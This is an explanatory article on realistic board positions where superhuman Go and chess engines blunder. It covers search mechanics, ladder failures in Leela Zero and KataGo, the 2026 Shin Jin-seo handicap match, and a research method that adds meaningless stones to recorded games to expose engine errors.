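# Realistic board positions on which superhuman Go and chess engines blunder

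## How these engines choose moves and what counts as a blunder

Go and chess engines are programs that play those games, and for years the strongest have beaten the best human players in ordinary play. In Go, researchers mostly study KataGo, an open-source engine that David Wu first released in 2019. In chess, the best-known open-source engines are Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero. All three still make mistakes in some positions that could arise in a real game, and a few of these mistakes are obvious to an amateur. Players found some of these positions by accident, and researchers built others by hand or wrote programs to search for them. In a few cases, an exact solution proves that the engine's move was a mistake.

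### The rules that matter

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a board, usually 19 by 19 lines. Stones don't move once placed. Stones of the same colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the whole group and removes it from the board.

An empty point that a group completely surrounds is an eye. The opponent normally cannot play there, because the new stone would have no liberty of its own, unless it fills the group's last liberty and so captures the group. A group with one eye can therefore be captured once the opponent has filled every other liberty, while a group with two separate eyes is safe because the opponent would have to fill both at once. Much of Go depends on whether a group can make two eyes or, failing that, capture the stones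 around it before they capture it. Weak players can often tell who will win such a race by counting liberties, which is why some engine mistakes look strange.

A Go game ends when both players pass. Each side then counts its stones and its territory, the empty points it surrounds, and White adds compensation for moving second (komi), commonly 7.5 points. The half point rules out draws. Human players agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. Programs need a mechanical rule, and KataGo's training mostly used a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes* (2023), a post from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, explains how they work. An empty region belongs to a colour only if it borders that colour alone, so one hopeless enemy stone can spoil a large territory unless an algorithm can prove the stone dead.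 The post describes games in which KataGo passed while far ahead by any human count and lost by the computer's count. Whether that pass was a mistake depends on the rules used, so anyone who calls a Go move an error has to specify the rules.

In Go, two players could capture and recapture a single stone forever, so the ko rule forbids a recapture that restores the position from before the opponent's last move. Superko is broader and forbids any move that recreates an earlier whole-board position. Because of these rules, the stones alone do not always determine which moves are legal, so a position must include the stones, the side to move and whatever history the rules need. A chess position likewise includes castling rights, repeated positions and the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move, since a player may claim a draw after fifty such moves by each side.

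With perfect play, every chess position is a win, a draw or a loss. For most positions nobody can compute which, so engines give them a numerical score instead. The traditional unit is the pawn. A knight or bishop is worth about three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine, with corrections for king safety, pawn structure and other factors. Klein (2022) explains in *Neural Networks for Chess* that an engine has to combine such an evaluation with search, because neither is enough alone. Klein's example is the "Greek gift", a well-known bishop sacrifice next to the castled king. Before any search, the position looks slightly better for White. A few moves deeper, White gives checkmate or wins material in every line, so the evaluation of the original position shifts in White's favor.

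Search cannot reach the end of most games, though, so the engine's choice of move depends on how it evaluates the positions where the search stops. Klein recalls a 2008 internet game between the engine Rybka and the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura. After 174 moves, the pawns had locked the board, Rybka was ahead in material, and a draw by repetition was available. Rybka's evaluation rated the extra material as an advantage, so the program avoided the repetition, eventually made a bad move to do so, and lost.

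### Networks, visits and the selection rule

KataGo and Leela Chess Zero follow the design of AlphaZero, a program DeepMind introduced in 2017. The design centres on a neural network with two outputs. One gives a probability to each legal move, and the other estimates the result of the game from the current position. These are usually called the policy network and the value network, although they share most of their layers.

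The engine looks ahead with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) instead of simply playing the move with the highest probability. MCTS builds a tree of possible continuations in rounds called visits (also "simulations" or, for Leela, "nodes"). Each visit starts at the current position and follows moves until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. The network evaluates that position, and the search uses the value to update the average for every move on the path. After a fixed number of visits, or when time runs out, the engine usually plays the move with the most visits.

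On the way down, at every position in the tree, the search takes the move with the highest value of

Q + c·P·√N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average value of the visits through the move so far, for the player to move. P is the probability the policy network gives the move, called its prior. N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number that went through the move, and c is a constant that sets the balance between the two terms. The search therefore visits a move either because it has done well so far or because it has a high prior and few visits. The second term shrinks as n grows, so in the long run results outweigh the prior. Engines in use change the details but keep the same general form.

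The engine trains through self-play, playing a very large number of games against itself. Training then adjusts the policy network to better match the distribution of moves that the search produced, and the value network to better predict the actual results. Better networks improve the search, which produces better training data. CHAI points out that this also creates a natural curriculum, since the opponent is always exactly as strong as the learner. However, unless the developers add other material, the training data contain only the kinds of position that arise when the engine plays itself. If both copies avoid some type of position, or misplay it in matching ways, nothing in self-play corrects the engine's estimate of those positions.

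Search makes KataGo much stronger. The networks that CHAI's researchers tested played at about the level of a top European professional when they chose moves straight from the policy network, without search. They were superhuman with 4,096 visits per move, and strongly so with 10 million. A claim that KataGo blunders in a given position therefore means little without the network version and the number of visits.

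Stockfish instead uses alpha-beta search, which tries moves and replies in order and drops a move as soon as one reply refutes it. If the first reply to a knight move wins a rook, and Stockfish has already found a better move, it can skip the other replies without changing the result of the search. Stockfish also searches less deeply after moves that its rules of thumb rank low, so it can miss something there. Since version 12, released in 2020, it has evaluated positions with a neural network small enough to run on an ordinary processor. One chess move changes very few of the network's inputs, so the design (NNUE, for "efficiently updatable neural network") reuses most of the first layer's arithmetic from one position to the next.

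In the matches that DeepMind published in 2018, AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish, which still used a hand-written evaluation, about 60 million. Neither approach is clearly better in general, though Klein judged in 2022 that alpha-beta search with a small network was the state of the art in chess and could beat Leela. The two kinds of engine are likely to fail in different positions, because an AlphaZero-style engine depends heavily on its large network's assessment of a position, whereas Stockfish can often correct a poor initial assessment by searching further. Even that correction may take a while. In a position from a 1927 Max Euwe game, Stockfish 12 ranked a quiet knight move first for some time before it switched to the much stronger pawn advance.

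### How a search passes over a good move

The selection rule makes it possible to work out roughly how long MCTS will ignore a move. Suppose the search has settled on a favourite, and that it credits some untried move with a value 0.3 lower. Values here run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, so a gap of 0.3 corresponds to 15 percentage points of winning chance. Set c to 1, and ignore the favourite's own bonus. For the untried move n is zero, so its bonus is P·√N, and the search first tries it when

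P·√N > 0.3, that is, when N > (0.3 / P)².

This takes about 9 visits with a prior of 0.1, about 900 with a prior of 0.01, and about 90,000 with a prior of 0.001, so each tenfold cut in the prior multiplies the number of visits by a hundred.

Ignoring the favourite's bonus makes a large relative difference only when the wait is short. If the favourite holds all the remaining probability, including its bonus raises the wait for the move with prior 0.1 from 9 visits to about 24, and the 90,000-visit wait to about 92,000.

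A first try is also only one visit. Suppose the untried move is a sacrifice that wins by force. If the value network rates the position after the sacrifice as winning, Q rises sharply and the move soon gets many more visits, so the only harm is the delay. If the network rates that position as badly as before, the gap stays at 0.3 and the move must wait again, with a smaller bonus because n is now 1. By the same calculation, the second visit comes at around 360,000 total visits and the tenth at around 9 million. Ten visits are very few for reading out a long combination. If a later move in the combination also has a low prior, its bonus grows only with the few visits that reach the position where it can be played.

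A low prior and a wrong value are separate faults. A low prior delays the search, and a longer search will make up for it, though this may take more compute than is available. A wrong value does more damage because the search uses values to decide which moves to keep exploring. Extra visits then help only when they reach positions that the value network judges correctly. Much of the disagreement about whether more search fixes blunders depends on which fault is present in the position.

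### Natural positions, misjudgements and blunders

It would not be very surprising if an engine failed on a board that no game could produce, so we distinguish three degrees of realism.

A Go position is legal here if every group has at least one liberty. A chess position is legal if each side has one king, no pawn stands on the first or last rank, and the player who has just moved is not in check. A position is reachable if some sequence of legal moves leads to it from the start. Some legal chess positions are unreachable. For example, if all eight white pawns are on their starting squares, White's dark-squared bishop cannot have moved, so a position that also has that bishop in the middle of the board is unreachable. In Go, every legal position is reachable because players may pass. Black can place all the black stones while White passes, and then White can place all the white stones while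 Black passes, with no captures. Reachability is therefore no test of realism in Go, and only a weak one in chess, where two players moving at random also produce reachable positions.

The useful category is near-natural positions, which are legal positions that came from a real game, differ from such a position by a small change, or could plausibly arise in play. The last criterion is open to dispute. The locked board from Rybka's game clearly counts because it happened, although few players will ever see another like it. Large cyclic groups in Go, which are chains of stones that close into a loop, seldom appear in human games, but CHAI reports that a player can reliably create them with a simple strategy.

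A misjudgement is a badly wrong estimate of who is winning. A blunder is a move that worsens the result under perfect play, from won to drawn or lost, or from drawn to lost. An engine can make either error without the other. It may give itself a 97% chance of winning in a lost position and still play the defence that is hardest to beat. It may also correctly rate a position as won and then choose the one natural-looking move that gives up the win.

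Some things that look like blunders are not. A Go engine that leads by thirty points can give away ten and still win, and many engines do this freely because their training rewards winning far more than the margin of victory. An engine in a lost position cannot blunder until its opponent errs. A sudden drop in an engine's own score hints at an earlier mistake, but the search may equally well have just corrected an old misjudgement. A search on several processor threads also varies from run to run, so an engine may blunder in a given position on some attempts and not on others, and careful experiments therefore repeat the test.

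### How anyone can tell that the engine is wrong

The target engine, the program being tested for blunders, plays better than the people studying it, so they have to justify calling one of its moves a blunder. There are four ways to do this.

The oldest way to identify a blunder is human inspection. A person reads out the position, counting the liberties or following the forced line to checkmate, and anyone else can check the work. This is excellent evidence when the line is short and forced, but poor evidence when it rests on feel. Stefan Meyer-Kahlen, who wrote the chess program Shredder, once asked a strong player what was wrong with one of its bad positional moves. By Klein's account, the answer was "Nah, you just don't play like that". The player may well have been right, but nobody could have verified it. Experts also misjudge engine moves. During the 1997 match against IBM's Deep Blue,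 Garry Kasparov suspected human help because the machine had declined to win a pawn. He later withdrew the charge, noting that current programs find the same move in seconds. After another game of the match, his team concluded that an odd rook move must reflect a very deep calculation, but according to Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of the machine's builders, the move was the result of a bug.

Researchers can check an engine's moves with a stronger engine, or with the same engine given many more visits. They can do this on thousands of positions without human review, but the checking engine may share the fault. Several Go engines that different teams trained separately misjudge the same cyclic groups, so agreement among them is weak evidence in those positions. The evidence for a blunder is much stronger when it comes with a concrete line of play that the target engine cannot answer.

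Contradictory evaluations reveal an error without the need for an outside judge. If an engine gives clearly different values to two positions that must have the same value, such as a position and its copy with the colours swapped and the board turned round to match, at least one of those values is wrong. This method does not show which one is wrong, or whether the engine would have played a bad move in either position.

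Finally, a move can be checked against an exact solution, which is a proved result. Complete tables exist for every chess ending with up to seven pieces, kings included, and solvers can settle some enclosed Go problems. But only a tiny share of the positions in which people care about an engine's choice are simple enough to solve.

### What "superhuman" means in 2026

"Superhuman" describes results in ordinary games from the usual starting position. Chess engines have long been superhuman in this sense. Deep Fritz beat the reigning world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, 4–2 in 2006, and since then grandmasters have mostly been given a starting advantage when they play engines. In Go, Lee Sedol lost 1–4 to DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016 and Ke Jie lost 0–3 to a later version in 2017, both without a handicap.

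In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul, losing the first badly and winning the other two. The conditions explain most of this result. 강 (2026), *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, a report in the Korean daily Electronic Times, gives the final game as a win by 11.5 points after 221 moves. The agency caption to its photograph confirms that Shin had a two-stone handicap, meaning two black stones were on the board before White's first move. The time limits also favoured Shin. According to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), from the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, he had five hours a game plus 30-second periods, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns.

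A two-stone handicap is large at this level. Before the engines, professionals used to say that the best of them would need about three stones against God. The Guangzhou paper values the two-stone handicap at about 17 points. *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金*, in the Hong Kong daily 信報, reports that Shin began the last game 18.5 points ahead, with an estimated winning chance of 99%. KataGo therefore started each game in an almost certainly lost position and could lose from there without blundering. The accounts of the two wins describe Shin protecting that lead, and nothing in them resembles an engine falling into a trap. In the second game Shin chose a long opening sequence that used up much of the board early, and the third had no large fight in the middle.

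The match is decent evidence of how far KataGo is ahead of the best human, but it provides hardly any evidence about KataGo's weak spots. Shin Jinseo won two of the three games with a two-stone handicap and far more time. This suggests that the best human is now within about two stones of KataGo when given that much extra time, though three games are too few for a precise estimate. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), a course that reviews the games, says humans can no longer compete with the top engines on even terms.

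PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* wrongly called Shin the first human to defeat KataGo. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur far weaker than Shin, had beaten it in 2022 by steering it into a kind of position that it misjudges. Pelrine had first studied the games of an adversary, a program trained only to beat a series of fixed and gradually stronger versions of KataGo.

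## Ladders and other Go weaknesses that players noticed

Years before Pelrine's games, Go players had noticed that programs strong enough to beat professionals sometimes failed at ladders, a way of capturing stones that beginners learn in their first few lessons. A ladder mistake is easy to verify because each step usually has only one sensible move, so anyone can follow the sequence to its end.

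### How a ladder works

A group with a single liberty is in atari, meaning the opponent can capture it on the next move. In a ladder, the attacker puts a group in atari, the defender adds a stone to escape, and the attacker puts the larger group in atari again. In the diagram below, O is a white stone, X is a black stone, and the numbers give the order of play. White plays the odd numbers.

```
. . . . . . .
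. . . 7 . . .
. . 3 6 8 9 .
. O 2 4 5 . .
. O X 1 . . .
. . O . . . .
```

White 1 leaves the black stone with one liberty, at 2. Black extends there and now has two liberties, at 3 and 4. White takes 3, and Black extends to 4. White 5 puts Black in atari again, in the same shape as after White 1 but one point higher and one point further right. The pattern repeats every four moves and runs diagonally across the board.

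If the path is clear, Black hits the edge and loses the whole chain. If a black stone stands on the path, Black connects to it, gains liberties and escapes, and White is left with a long line of weak stones. Players call such a stone a ladder breaker, and it may be fifteen lines away from where the ladder starts. White should start a ladder only if it works, and Black should run only if it doesn't.

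A human traces a ladder's diagonal by eye and remembers the answer until somebody plays near it. This is much harder for an AlphaZero-style engine. The Go networks discussed here are convolutional, so in each layer a point receives information only from the points next to it. A comment on the LessWrong post *Go has been un-solved* compares this to a game of telephone. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a study of the internal workings of Leela Zero, an open-source copy of DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, says that information moves at most two points per block of layers, so it needs at least nine blocks to cross the board. Networks with 20 or 40 blocks have enough range, but they still have to learn that in a ladder a distant stone matters even when all the points in between are empty.

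Search helps less with ladders than one might expect. A ladder across the whole board takes about 60 moves, so reading it takes at least 60 visits even if the policy network ranks the right move first every time. Until the search reaches the end of the ladder, it averages in the value network's guesses about half-finished ladders. The result also applies only to that branch, so if the same ladder comes up after a different exchange elsewhere on the board, the search has to read it again from the beginning.

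### What ELF OpenGo's developers measured

Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) tested ladders systematically in *ELF OpenGo*, a paper on Facebook's open-source reimplementation of AlphaZero. Using about 80,000 visits per move, an early version of the engine won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30, including Shin Jin-seo, then ranked fifth. In some of those games the engine's estimate of its own chances fell suddenly, which the paper attributes to weaknesses such as ladders, but the professionals never held on to the advantage.

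For the ladder test, the team took 100 games containing ladders from CGOS, a server where Go programs play each other and where the team had entered the early version. They extracted the decisive ladder position from each game, then rotated and reflected it to get eight variants. All the positions are therefore near-natural. The team tested successive versions of a new 20-block network on these positions during its training, which lasted 1.5 million steps and used about 20 million self-play games. They used two search settings, 1,600 and 6,400 visits per move.

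The mistake rate fluctuated a good deal, but it generally fell while the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) stayed constant. It rose after the team reduced the learning rate, then fell again. The network still made ladder mistakes late in training, and four times as much search generally reduced but did not eliminate them. Tian and colleagues plotted the rates as curves and gave no exact figures in the text. The rates are also weak evidence of how often ELF OpenGo made mistakes in ordinary games, because the team chose positions where a ladder was decisive.

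They suspected that convolutional networks lack the right built-in assumptions for ladders and so memorise particular situations. They did not test this explanation, and later work on Leela Zero supports only part of it.

### Leela Zero

The original AlphaGo received the outcome of a ladder search as an input, according to DeepMind's paper, quoted in the forum thread *Deep learning and ladder blindness*. DeepMind removed this input from AlphaGo Zero to show that self-play alone was enough, and Leela Zero also lacked it. By January 2018, players in another thread, *Leela Zero Stuck*, were discussing Leela Zero's trouble with ladders against a human opponent. One of them suggested mutual blindness, in which both copies of the engine misjudge the same ladders during self-play.

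In *How LZ reads out ladders*, the Australian amateur xela later compared seven Leela Zero networks on two positions. The networks ranged from an early one with 5 blocks to a late one with 40, and each had 2,000 visits. In the first position, White could start a ladder that worked. In the second, a black stone in the far corner broke the ladder, so starting it was a mistake.

| Network | Blocks | Prior for ladder move, ladder works | Prior for ladder move, ladder broken | Visits to the broken ladder | Started the broken ladder? |
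|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | 28% | 29% | 239 | No |
| 57 | 5 | 54% | 57% | 494 | No |
| 91 | 6 | 53% | 54% | 494 | No |
| 116 | 10 | 50% | 47% | 1,852 | Yes |
| 157 | 15 | 88% | 93% | 1,983 | Yes |
| 173 | 20 | 78% | 82% | 1,943 | Yes |
| 258 | 40 | 97% | 3% | 4 | No |

Only the 40-block network's prior distinguished the two positions. Networks 57 and 91 avoided the broken ladder by searching through the sequence, which took network 57 a little over 500 visits. Network 45 also avoided it, but probably not because it detected that the ladder was broken, since it chose the same move elsewhere in both positions, including the one where it should have started the ladder.

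The three networks in the middle did worse here than the small ones, although they were stronger players. In network 116's search, Black's escape had a prior of only 6%, so it received 34 visits. These followed the ladder part of the way, to a position that the value network scored as 79% for White, although Black was about to escape. The low prior limited the reading, and the wrong value then led the search to spend its visits elsewhere. Both faults also appeared in the previous section.

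xela wondered whether a bigger network had simply solved the problem. Another player in xela's thread, ez4u, then tried network 266, also from the 40-block generation, on the working ladder. White started it, and Black answered with a distant stone that broke it. The network's preferred reply was a move near that stone that did not repair the ladder. After 1.3 million visits, only three had tried Black's escape. When ez4u played the escape on the board, White's estimated chances dropped within 2,000 visits. So the search could read the ladder perfectly well, but it had hardly looked. KataGo 1.3.3, with a 15-block network, dealt with the same position in 252 visits.

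*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* suggests that the 40-block Leela Zero network had learned more than a list of memorised positions. The researchers tested the policy network alone on 50 pairs of boards with the start of a ladder, one board in each pair with a breaker and one without. The move that continued the ladder typically got a probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one. They then copied one channel of the network's internal values, in the first five layers, from the boards with a breaker to the boards without. This produced about 80% of the difference. However, the network had separate mechanisms for the four directions in which a ladder can run, and the boards were simple, with a single stone as the breaker. The network probably had a good rule of thumb that failed in more complicated positions. Players in the *Leela Zero progress thread* still complained that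 ladders sometimes ruined games for the 40-block networks.

These mistakes are repeatable, because anyone can set up xela's position and watch network 173 start the broken ladder. They are much less reliable for winning whole games, because the opponent has to reach such a position and then outplay the engine for the rest of the game.

### KataGo's ladder reader and liberty counts

David Wu gave KataGo a hand-written routine that reads ladders. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), the paper that introduced the engine, lists the network's inputs, which include the stones that a ladder can capture and the moves that would catch a group in one. Because the network receives these results with every position it evaluates, it doesn't have to carry information across the board to read a ladder, and the search doesn't have to read the same ladder again in every branch. The network still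 has to evaluate whether the capture is worth a move.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), the paper about the adversary whose games Pelrine studied, includes a survey of known Go-engine failures based largely on discussion with Wu. It describes the ladder problem as solved in KataGo, which seems right for ordinary ladders but has exceptions. In *KataGo Ladder Blindness* (December 2021), a player called sunshower posted a position from a game between KataGo and Leela Zero. The top-rated 40-block KataGo network of the time chose a losing move there after more than 500,000 visits, because it relied on a ladder that did not work. An older KataGo network had no trouble with the position. Wu replied that the engine was misreading a deep ladder-breaking tactic and that this was not exactly a blind spot. A ladder reader checks the current position, so it can miss exchanges that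 will put a ladder breaker in place a few moves later.

The input can also hurt play, because the search explores a chase less when the input marks the ladder as a failure. Occasionally a player should chase such a ladder anyway, because the forcing moves along the way kill a different group on the far side of the board. Lee Sedol won a well-known game this way. These positions are rare enough that the input is still worth using.

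KataGo's inputs also mark stones with one, two or three liberties. Networks count the liberties of small groups well but have trouble with very large, sprawling ones. Leela Zero, which had no such input, sometimes failed to register that a large group was in atari. In a game described in *Is it so hard for LZ to understand this?*, its network 203 estimated its chance of winning at up to 90% and missed the danger of filling its own liberty, even with 10,000 visits. The known examples of such errors are isolated positions that an intermediate player would judge correctly, and none comes with a method for producing similar ones in other games. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports that the liberty input reduces these errors in KataGo. But the input stops at three liberties, so the network still has to estimate higher counts, and KataGo continued to misjudge large cyclic groups.

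### The Flying Dagger and mirror Go

In Chinese Go slang, a flying dagger is a prepared surprise move in the opening (wolfking, *Wu Yiming's Flying Dagger*). The most notorious is named after the professional Mi Yuting. It begins as an ordinary corner sequence and branches into extremely complicated variations, some of which require an unusual move to avoid a disadvantage. If the policy network gives that move a tiny prior, the search may not examine it in time. No short routine can work out the right move, so David Wu added a large collection of variations to KataGo's training. Other engines still played some of them badly in 2022. A player who has memorised the refutation could repeat it against an engine that keeps choosing the same variation, but this gains only an opening advantage, and a superhuman engine has the rest of the game to win it back.

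In mirror Go, one player copies each of the other's moves on the diagonally opposite side of the board. The strategy works better for White, because if the board stays symmetrical, Black gains only the centre point, which is not enough to make up for komi. Self-play games rarely if ever contain a mirroring opponent, so the network has little experience of one. But a game is long, and the engine only has to come across one good move that breaks the symmetry.

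The player who started the thread *Mirror Go as white* found that KataGo kept the game even for a long time while building an enormous capturing race around the middle. It finally decided the race by taking the centre point, which White cannot copy. Wu explained in the thread that KataGo has special code to counter mirroring, which nudges it gently towards such plans and more forcefully in harder cases. By default the code is active when KataGo plays but not when it analyses, because it distorts the reported winning chances. A program that plays KataGo's top analysis move may therefore lack this defence. Mirroring occasionally beats engines without special code, but not consistently.

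### Why such repairs need a known flaw

Wu could write the ladder reader because players had already identified the problem and a short program can work out an ordinary ladder exactly. Players have also identified many weaknesses that a short program can't work out. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, a post about KataGo's training, lists long-distance fights and unusual shapes as known weaknesses, and says humans sometimes do better than engines in these positions. Its example is problem 120 of the *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a classic Japanese collection, where earlier engines missed many of the key moves. No simple routine could supply the answer to this problem as an input. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go* (2025) notes that AlphaZero-like programs have still not produced a definitive result on a notoriously hard problem from the same book.

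The cyclic weakness did not meet the first condition either. The researchers who trained the adversary learned of it only from the adversary's games, and nobody had known that an opponent could exploit it consistently.

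## Adding one or two meaningless stones to recorded Go games

*Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that finds engine mistakes without knowing in advance what causes them, whereas players discovered the ladder problem by watching engines lose stones to it. The program takes a position from a recorded game, adds one or two stones that should make no difference, and checks whether the target engine now picks a losing move or badly misjudges the position. Because only one or two stones are added, the altered positions are close to ones from real games.

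The idea comes from image recognition, where a change to a photograph that nobody would notice can make a neural network mistake one object for another. Researchers call the changed photograph an adversarial example. The usual methods for finding such photographs don't work in Go because they adjust every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the network's error, and a point on a Go board can only be empty, black or white. A person can also see at once that the photograph still shows the same object, whereas even a strong player may not know whether an extra stone has changed who is winning. A Go engine also searches ahead, so it may correct its network's mistake.

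One example comes from a game AlphaGo Zero played against itself. Black can kill a group of white stones by playing at E1, and KataGo with 50 visits plays there. Lan and colleagues added a stone at B19, near the top left corner, and another at P1, on the bottom edge. KataGo then switched to E11, which saves four black stones but gives up the much larger gain from killing the white group. An amateur can see that E1 is still the better move. KataGo missed it because its prior for E1 had become so small that in 50 visits it did not discover how good the move was.

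### Which stones are meaningless

Call the recorded position s and the altered one s′. Lan and colleagues set three conditions:

1. s′ differs from s by very few stones.
2. s′ is equivalent to s, with the same side to move and about the same chance of winning, and a much weaker player can confirm this.
3. The target engine handles s correctly and s′ wrongly, and the weaker player can recognise the mistake.

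Lan and colleagues point out that the third condition separates these errors from ladder mistakes, because here the engine has already found a good move on almost the same board.

The program creates s′ by adding two turns to the end of the game record, so the player to move stays the same. In the one-stone attack, one player places a stone and the other passes. In the two-stone attack, each player places a stone.

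Nobody has an exact solution for these positions, so an examiner has to supply the reference values. The examiner was KataGo's 40-block network with 800 visits. Let V(s) be its estimate of the chance that the side to move will win, on a scale from 0 to 1. A stone counts as meaningless if adding it, without changing whose turn it is, moves this estimate by no more than a threshold η_eq, which the team set at 0.1. In other words, placing the stone is worth about as much as passing. In the two-stone attack each stone has to meet this test separately, and in both attacks the final position must satisfy

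|V(s) − V(s′)| ≤ η_eq.

The program also places stones only in secure territory. KataGo's network predicts who will own each point at the end of the game, from −1 for certainly White to 1 for certainly Black, and the program uses only points with values below −0.8 or above 0.8. An amateur can easily check that these stones are meaningless. A stone in a player's own secure territory fills a point that already counted for that player, so the count doesn't change, and a stone in the opponent's secure territory is dead.

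This restriction makes mistakes harder to find. In the four collections where the team compared the two settings, the two-stone attack found a losing move for KataGo's policy network in every game without the restriction and in 80% to 100% of games with it, depending on the collection.

The examiner also relies on a neural network, so the added stones may mislead it as well. The program therefore gives the examiner a hint, namely its own best move from the recorded position. It plays this move in s′, evaluates the result, and uses the higher of two estimates:

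V(s′) = max(estimate for s′, 1 − estimate for the opponent after the hinted move).

Suppose the examiner overlooks the right move and rates s′ at 0.30, but gives the opponent only 0.05 after that move. The program then uses 0.95. The hint makes it possible to test KataGo against an examiner with the same network, but it corrects only underestimates of s′. An examiner that overrates the position after the hinted move will still overrate s′.

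### When the engine counts as wrong

The value attack looks for misjudgements. Write v for the target engine's own estimate, with or without search. The attack succeeds if

|v(s) − V(s)| ≤ η_correct and |v(s′) − V(s′)| ≥ η_adv.

The team set η_correct at 0.15 and mostly used 0.5 or 0.7 for η_adv. If the examiner rates both positions at about 0.8, an engine whose rating drops from 0.75 to 0.2 fails at η_adv = 0.5.

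The policy attack looks for bad moves. A new move is not necessarily a bad one, since many positions have several good moves, so the program measures how much winning chance each move gives up by the examiner's estimate. It compares the move that the target engine chose in s with the move that it chose in s′, and checks both moves in both positions:

| | Engine's move in s | Engine's move in s′ |
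|---|---|---|
| Cost in the recorded position s | at most 0.15 | at least η_adv |
| Cost in the altered position s′ | at most 0.1 | at least η_adv |

An amateur can then compare two moves, one good on both boards and one bad on both, which is much easier than evaluating a whole position.

Since the estimates run from 0 to 1, a drop of more than 0.5 always takes the player from above 0.5 to below it. The move may still not be a blunder, because a position that the examiner rates at 0.55 may already have been lost. The 0.7 level is safer, because the player's estimated chance must fall from at least 0.7 to at most 0.3.

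### How the program searches a game

A game lasts about 300 moves, with about 150 legal moves at a typical turn. After the program drops positions that are too hard to judge and added stones that matter, an average game still leaves about 600,000 altered positions. Running the examiner on all of them would take 480 million network evaluations, so Lan and colleagues use two shortcuts.

The first is to start at the end of the game and work backwards. A stone that would gain something late in the game would almost certainly have gained something earlier, when the area was less settled. So once the program has found that a stone matters, it repeats the full check at earlier turns only if a quick evaluation suggests the answer has changed.

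The team proves this under the simplifying assumptions that the order of moves doesn't matter, that an extra stone never hurts its owner, and that the move played was the best one with or without the extra stone. Playing the best move doesn't change a position's value, so the value stays the same before and after the move whether or not the extra stone is on the board. If the stone gains something after the move, it must therefore gain the same amount before it. Real games sometimes break these assumptions, and the program may then overlook a usable stone.

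The second shortcut avoids running the examiner on s′. In a successful value attack, v(s′) is at least η_adv away from V(s′), while V(s′) is at most η_eq away from V(s). Hence

|v(s′) − V(s)| ≥ |v(s′) − V(s′)| − |V(s′) − V(s)| ≥ η_adv − η_eq.

With thresholds of 0.5 and 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.4. The examiner has already computed V(s), so the program only has to evaluate s′ with the target engine. If the result is within 0.4 of V(s), the attack can't have succeeded, so the program rejects s′. This step rejects more than 99% of the altered positions.

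For the policy attack, the program first checks whether the engine's new move would have been bad in s. It can reuse the examiner's answer for every pair of stones that leads the engine to play the same move.

In the value attack on KataGo's network at the 0.5 level, the program evaluated an average of 6,152 positions per game with the target network and 68 with the examiner, which uses 800 network evaluations per position. That makes 6,152 + 68 × 800 = 60,552 network evaluations. A brute-force search would have run the examiner on all 6,152 positions, for a total of 4,921,600, or about 81 times as many. The paper gives the speed-up as 80. For the policy attack on KataGo at the 0.7 level, the speed-up was 232.

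### Results for the networks without search

The team tested KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and CGI, a research engine that two of the paper's authors had helped develop. KataGo was by far the strongest, winning more than 99% of its games against Leela Zero when both used 800 visits. The test set contained 99 games from five collections. Each cell in the table shows the share of games in which the one-stone attack succeeded, followed by the share for the two-stone attack.

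| Engine | Value, η_adv = 0.5 | Value, η_adv = 0.7 | Policy, η_adv = 0.5 | Policy, η_adv = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | 99% / 100% | 86% / 94% | 70% / 92% | 55% / 82% |
| Leela Zero | 90% / 98% | 70% / 84% | 92% / 97% | 75% / 93% |
| ELF OpenGo | 92% / 100% | 65% / 87% | 93% / 97% | 77% / 88% |
| CGI | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 87% / 96% | 75% / 89% |

A game counts as a success if just one of its many altered positions works, so the success rate can be high even if added stones rarely confuse KataGo. At the 0.5 level, the two-stone value attack succeeded against KataGo in every game after trying an average of 6,152 positions, so KataGo's value network failed on roughly one position in 6,000. CGI's value network failed after an average of only 40.

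KataGo, the strongest of the four engines, had the policy network that was hardest to mislead, but its value network was easier to mislead than those of Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. A network can therefore choose moves better than its rivals while estimating the result less reliably. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, found a similar mismatch in AlphaZero. Its policy and value outputs contradicted each other in many positions, and its value estimates generalised poorly even where its policy played optimally. Their modified training method reduced these contradictions by up to 76%.

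When Lan and colleagues raised η_adv to 0.9 for KataGo, the two-stone attack still succeeded in 62% of games for value and 48% for policy. An error of that size means that the network rates a nearly certain win as a nearly certain loss, or loses a nearly certain win with a single move.

The program found mistakes in games by every kind of player. At the 0.7 level, averaged over the four engines, the two-stone attacks had these success rates:

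| Source of the games | Value | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero against itself | 89% | 82% |
| AlphaGo Zero against AlphaGo Master, an earlier DeepMind program | 95% | 94% |
| AlphaGo Master against top human players | 81% | 80% |
| LG Cup finals, 2001–2020 | 95% | 96% |
| Asian TV Cup finals, 2001–2020 | 95% | 88% |
| Amateur games from the Fox server | 94% | 87% |

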